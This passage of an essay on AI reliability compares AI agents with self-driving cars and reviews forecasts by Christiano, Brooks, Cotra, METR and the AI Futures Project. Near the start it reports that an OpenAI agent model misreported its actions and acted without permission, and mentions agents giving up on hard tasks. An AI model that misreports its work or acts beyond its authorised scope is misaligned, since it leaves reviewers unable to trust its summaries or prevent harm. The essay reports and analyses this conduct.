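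Both faults undermine the checking that makes an imperfect agent useful. If an agent misreports its actions, a reviewer can't rely on its summary and has to reconstruct what it did, so the eight-minute check takes much longer. If it acts without permission, it may do harm before anyone checks its work.

More testing and repair had not made every model more dependable than the last. OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is a gain of about 0.3 of a nine, but GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on such "laziness". Headset designers face a similar trade-off between a wider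 view and a sharper one.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It is unclear how far short the model fell, and OpenAI set the bar itself. Still, the company gave up a more capable product because it was not dependable enough, as Karpathy's comparison with driving would predict for agents that act on their own.

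### Which kinds of work are most like driving

The comparison fits individual tasks better than whole professions. A programmer may write a throwaway script in the morning and change a payment system in the afternoon, and only the second task needs many nines of reliability. The table describes typical cases. A task is more like driving when mistakes do more harm, checks are slower or less effective, and there is no safe way to stop.

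| Kind of work | Cost of an error | Ease of checking | Available fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype program for one person | Usually some lost time | Easy: run it and look | Throw it away or try again |
| Routine change to production code | Often small, occasionally very large | Tests catch many faults but can miss security holes | Delay the release or reverse the change |
| Research summary | A bad decision by the reader | Slow: compare it with the sources | Have a person redo the doubtful parts |
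| Customer refunds and bookings | Lost money or a missed trip | Simple rules can catch wrong amounts, but odd requests need judgement | Pass the customer to an employee |
| Translation of hospital instructions | Possible harm to a patient | Needs someone fluent in both languages | Use a professional translator |
| Changes to a live database | Lost or leaked data | Good if a person approves each step, too late afterwards | Restore a backup, though this can't undo a leak |
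| Driving with nobody at the wheel | Injury or death within seconds | Almost no time to check | Stop safely or ask for remote assistance, if there is time |

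## Forecasting when a useful system will become dependable

Even if we know how many nines of reliability a task needs, we don't know when a system will reach them. For more than a decade people have predicted when self-driving cars would arrive, and they have bet money on AI, so there is now a record to check.

### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving rides would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because almost everyone he asked disagreed with him. That April he put the chance at 60%, but by 2018 his estimate was below 50%. When the deadline came, only Phoenix clearly counted.

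Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026. According to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026), it added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to the six areas it already served. Reaching ten areas took almost ten years, compared with the little over seven that Christiano had allowed.

In July 2023 he also gave a median forecast of about 2.5 years, or January 2026, for when the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo launched in its tenth area a month after that date. But one of the ten, Orlando, is not among the 50 largest cities, and SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026) reports that only invited riders could use the four new services at first.

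A stricter count, which includes only cities where anyone can hail a car, gives a later date. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo was in 14 cities by early September. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Dallas opened to everyone on 4 August, and a later entry adds San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. If the six older areas were also open to everyone by then, Waymo reached ten such cities about nine months after Christiano's median date.

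That is a good forecast on either count, though one success is little evidence of skill. Christiano changed the number from two years to two and a half within a minute of posting it, and told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable his estimate was. He gave 3.5 years for a service that could handle more than half of a city's commutes. That period ends in January 2027, and the forecast looks likely to fail as long as California keeps the cars off its freeways.

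Counting the cities with robotaxi service was already difficult in 2023. One reader listed about eight where Cruise was operating or seemed likely to start, and some of these had waiting lists. Three months later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Christiano now thinks he should have said 30% to 40% in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Someone who said 60% gave the actual outcome a 40% chance, and someone who said 10% gave it a 90% chance. The outcome was only 2.25 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast, which is weak evidence about whose judgement was better.

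He also disputes the popular story that experts were wildly optimistic. Most people he asked in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. This was a small sample of people he happened to argue with, but it suggests that the optimism people remember came largely from headlines, company valuations and Elon Musk. A high valuation doesn't require optimism, since a modest chance of an enormous market can justify it.

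### What companies promised and what a sceptic predicted

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has followed self-driving since hearing Dickmanns present his work in 1987. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a post from May 2019, quotes a list of Musk's promises and adds a prediction of his own. The 2018 entry in the table comes from Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*

| Year | Promise or prediction | What happened |
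|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk: Teslas will have complete autonomy by 2017 | Tesla began some robotaxi rides without an employee on board in January 2026 |
| 2016 | Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | It had not happened by May 2019 |
| 2017 | Musk: people will safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Drivers still had to watch the road in 2019 |
| 2018 | Fiat Chrysler: Waymo will buy up to 62,000 minivans | Waymo's whole driverless fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 |
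| 2019 | Musk: a million cars that need no attention by 2020 | None |
| 2019 | Brooks: no Tesla robotaxis at the end of 2020 | Correct |

Brooks stated his prediction so that anyone could check it. A car would count only if it had no safety driver, drove on ordinary streets, and took paying members of the public where they chose to go. Musk, who was selling cars, often made vaguer promises. Waymo's fleet is still only 7% of the minivan figure, though that figure was a maximum rather than a forecast.

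Brooks was too pessimistic about Waymo, the industry's leader. In the same post he doubted that autonomous cars would be on the roads within a few years, but Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix 17 months later. He also expected capable cars to need changes to roads and communication between vehicles. Waymo instead used detailed maps and better sensors on ordinary streets.

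The forecasts of Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, varied in timing and accuracy with the event he was forecasting. He had hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he expected them to spread over 30 to 50 years. But readers of Brooks's post found interviews from the same period in which he correctly expected small services within five years and wrongly expected tens of thousands of vehicles.

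### A bet against fast progress in AI

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI, expecting progress to be slower than it was. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Barnett and Besiroglu challenged the idea that AI could become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026.

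| Event | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Doubtful: average scores were around 90%, but some subjects' answer keys contained many errors |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of computing | The first was far off, and the second is hard to settle because companies keep costs private |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
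| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems at the first try | Unclear: developers had largely moved to other tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal score |
| A robot that washes and stacks dishes at near-human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | Not met: companies had shown robots handling dishes, but without the required failure rates |
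| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Not met: Tesla published crash rates, which leave out mistakes that drivers corrected |

Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December. They were right to expect to lose, since at least two events happened before the deadline. But the second clear success came less than six months before the deadline, so the bet was closer than their early concessions suggest.

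Of the seven items on the list, only the dish-washing robot and the Tesla software had to keep failures rare while working in the physical world, and both missed the deadline. The mathematics and programming items required at most 90% reliability. Seven items are too few to tell whether the robot and the car were late because they needed more reliability or because they were physical machines.

Barnett later said he still suspected they had been right about the robot. He regretted the Tesla threshold of one major mistake per 100,000 miles, or five nines per mile, because he had meant to describe human-level driving and most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. He had chosen the failure rate without working out what it meant in ordinary use.

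More recent forecasts have also been too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra had expected that much growth to take much longer.

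### Turning nines into years

A forecast is easier to check if it separates the improvement of the system from the work that follows:

years = (nines needed − nines now) / nines gained per year + years to prove it + years to roll it out

The forecaster first has to specify a use and the highest failure rate acceptable for it. "Self-driving" could mean a taxi in dry suburbs or a car that goes anywhere in snow. The forecaster then needs the current failure rate in that use and a record long enough to estimate how fast the rate is falling.

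Self-driving cars provide a rough test of the method. At the start of 2017, a forecaster could have compared a rough estimate of 144 miles between failures in 2010 with Waymo's 5,100 miles per disengagement in 2016. That is a gain of 1.55 nines in six years, or 0.26 a year. Reaching one failure per 526,000 miles, the rate of reported crashes for human drivers, would require another two nines.

At the average pace, the cars would reach the threshold in late 2024. At the much faster 2016 pace of 0.61 nines a year, they would reach it in spring 2020. The first public driverless service opened in October 2020, near the early end of that range. This agreement is partly luck, because most disengagements would not have become crashes and the threshold was chosen with hindsight.

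Rollout then took Waymo about as long again: five years and four months to go from one area open to the public to ten areas with at least limited service. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people often confuse how long research takes with how long adoption takes. He thinks even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies need over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy.

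In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also separates when AI will be able to do jobs from when it will actually do them. He gives an even chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median estimate is that it will take another ten years for AI to actually do half of them, with a 25% chance that it will take less than three. He bases the ten years on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread, and on the faster adoption of AI so far.

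Brooks's 20 years is probably too long for organisations that already want the product. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But an AI company is an unusually willing customer, and a hospital or a court would have to change its rules as well as its software.

### The calculation for AI agents

Take a task on which an agent succeeds half the time, and suppose that its failure rate is constant over the length of a task. To succeed 99% of the time on the same task, the agent needs a 50% horizon 69 times as long:

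log₂ 69 ≈ 6.1 doublings

Each further nine requires a horizon ten times as long, which is another 3.3 doublings.

The answer in years depends on how quickly horizons double. Cotra says they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or about once every seven months. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The same forecasting group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

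METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives much longer times:

| | Doublings needed | Years at 4 months each | Years at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, 50% to 99% | 6.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Each further nine | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| METR's curve, 50% to 99% | 11.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Each further nine | 5.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

An agent that succeeds half the time today could therefore reach 99% in late 2028 or not until mid-2033. Reaching 99.99% could take between about four and 13 years.

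Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by only about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

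The choice of task can shift the forecast date by more than a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check as on METR's tasks. That difference equals about 17 months of progress at the same pace. The author had expected a factor of only four.

Naam finds a large gap in the other direction for everyday research work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's number for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmarks imply horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If horizons double every four months, everyday research work lags those forecasts by 20 or 21 months, and Naam argues that horizons on real work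 are also growing more slowly.

OpenAI's internal results allow a more direct estimate. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. We can use these figures to estimate when the agents would reach 99% if that pace continued.

- If the failure rate keeps falling by the same proportion, it takes 6.6 years.
- If the agents fail at a constant rate within each task and their horizon keeps doubling at the implied pace of 7.6 months, it takes 4.0 years.
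- If the odds of success keep multiplying by the same factor, as they would on METR's curve with a steadily doubling horizon, it takes 2.6 years.

All three forecasts start from the same two measurements. They disagree because a system that succeeds about 50% of the time has gained only a small fraction of its first nine (90% reliability), and small differences in the assumed shape of the curve lead to large differences later. A forecaster would do better with monthly results for one fixed set of tasks, continued until the success rate is well above 90%.

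Proving that a system has reached a given reliability takes additional work. By the rule of three, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Agents can do that many in a day, but someone has to check that each result is right. At eight minutes per check, that takes 400 hours. Showing 99.99% reliability would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and showing 99.9999% would take 200 person-years.

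The evidence may also expire before anyone finishes collecting it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

### Choosing examples because they were late

People cite self-driving cars and virtual reality as examples of a long last stretch because both took longer than their supporters expected. When a technology becomes dependable soon after its first demonstration, there is no delay to explain. If 30 out of 100 promising technologies took more than ten years to become dependable, and people wrote only about those 30, readers would conclude that all promising technologies take that long.

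Lee's January 2025 essay compares the mood in the AI industry to the mood in self-driving in 2018, when Lee believed that large-scale driverless services were close. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but we know that hopes in 2018 were excessive only because we have seen what happened to self-driving afterwards. Nobody in 2025 knew what would happen to AI.

Other examples suggest the opposite. One of Brooks's readers recalled that in 2014 experts thought a program able to beat the best Go players was at least ten years away, but a program beat one of those players in 2016. Even for virtual reality the evidence is mixed, since Abrash's 2014 forecast of a good consumer headset was nearly right but his 2016 forecast of variable focus was not.

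Lists of predictions made in advance are better evidence. Christiano says that his predictions about AI over seven years missed about equally often in both directions. He was judging his own record, but it at least includes forecasts that nobody would have remembered for being late. The 2022 bet is useful for the same reason, although the people who made it chose events they considered difficult.

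Neither list is large enough to show how long the gap between useful and dependable usually is. To estimate this, researchers would need to select technologies when they are first successfully demonstrated and follow all of them, including those that later fail. The delay in self-driving cars shows that a gap of a decade or more is possible, but not that it is typical.

### Karpathy's decade and a forecast of 2027

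In October 2025 Karpathy said that artificial general intelligence, by which he meant roughly an AI that could do a human employee's job, was a decade away. Thirteen months later the AI Futures Project forecast that something more powerful would arrive within about a year. The forecasts make different assumptions about reliability and about how much AI speeds up AI research.

Karpathy based his forecast of a decade on the march of nines he had seen at Tesla. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but hard. He saw AI's help with research as a continuation of older programming tools, so he did not expect it to suddenly speed up progress.

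He quickly changed his mind about how useful coding agents are. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, quotes him in December 2025 saying that programming was being "dramatically refactored" after he had tried newer ones. This doesn't commit him to an earlier date for dependable agents.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

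Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, the pace rose 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72), the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

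Few forecasters had expected such a large speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave it less than a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Infobae notes that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

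Lifland and colleagues extrapolate measures other than nines, such as researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, the share of research tasks at each level of automation, and "research taste", or skill at choosing promising experiments. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a good reason for moving away from time horizons. It was unclear which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

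Leaving the nines of reliability out of a forecast about research inside an AI company may do little harm, because a failed experiment uses some computing time and the agent can usually run it again. An AI researcher with good ideas and a high failure rate could be more valuable than a human team. The omission matters much more in the forecast about virtually all tasks, because many of those must be done reliably on the first attempt.

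The group's dates have also moved a lot. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. By April 2026, group member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast then placed a more demanding milestone in 2027. Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is sensible, but shifts this large suggest that the error bars should be several years wide.

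Other forecasters lean the same way with less confidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon. In 2023 Christiano gave only about a 30% chance of AI with a transformative economic effect by July 2033.

The November evidence makes ten years look too long for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It is much weaker evidence against a decade for AI employees that nobody has to check, since adding several more nines of reliability, proving that reliability and rolling the systems out could easily take that long even at today's pace. If OpenAI's agents keep improving on its own measurements as they did from March to October, they will complete between 73% and 87% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at the end of 2027. A result well above that range would mean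 that reliability was accelerating along with capability.
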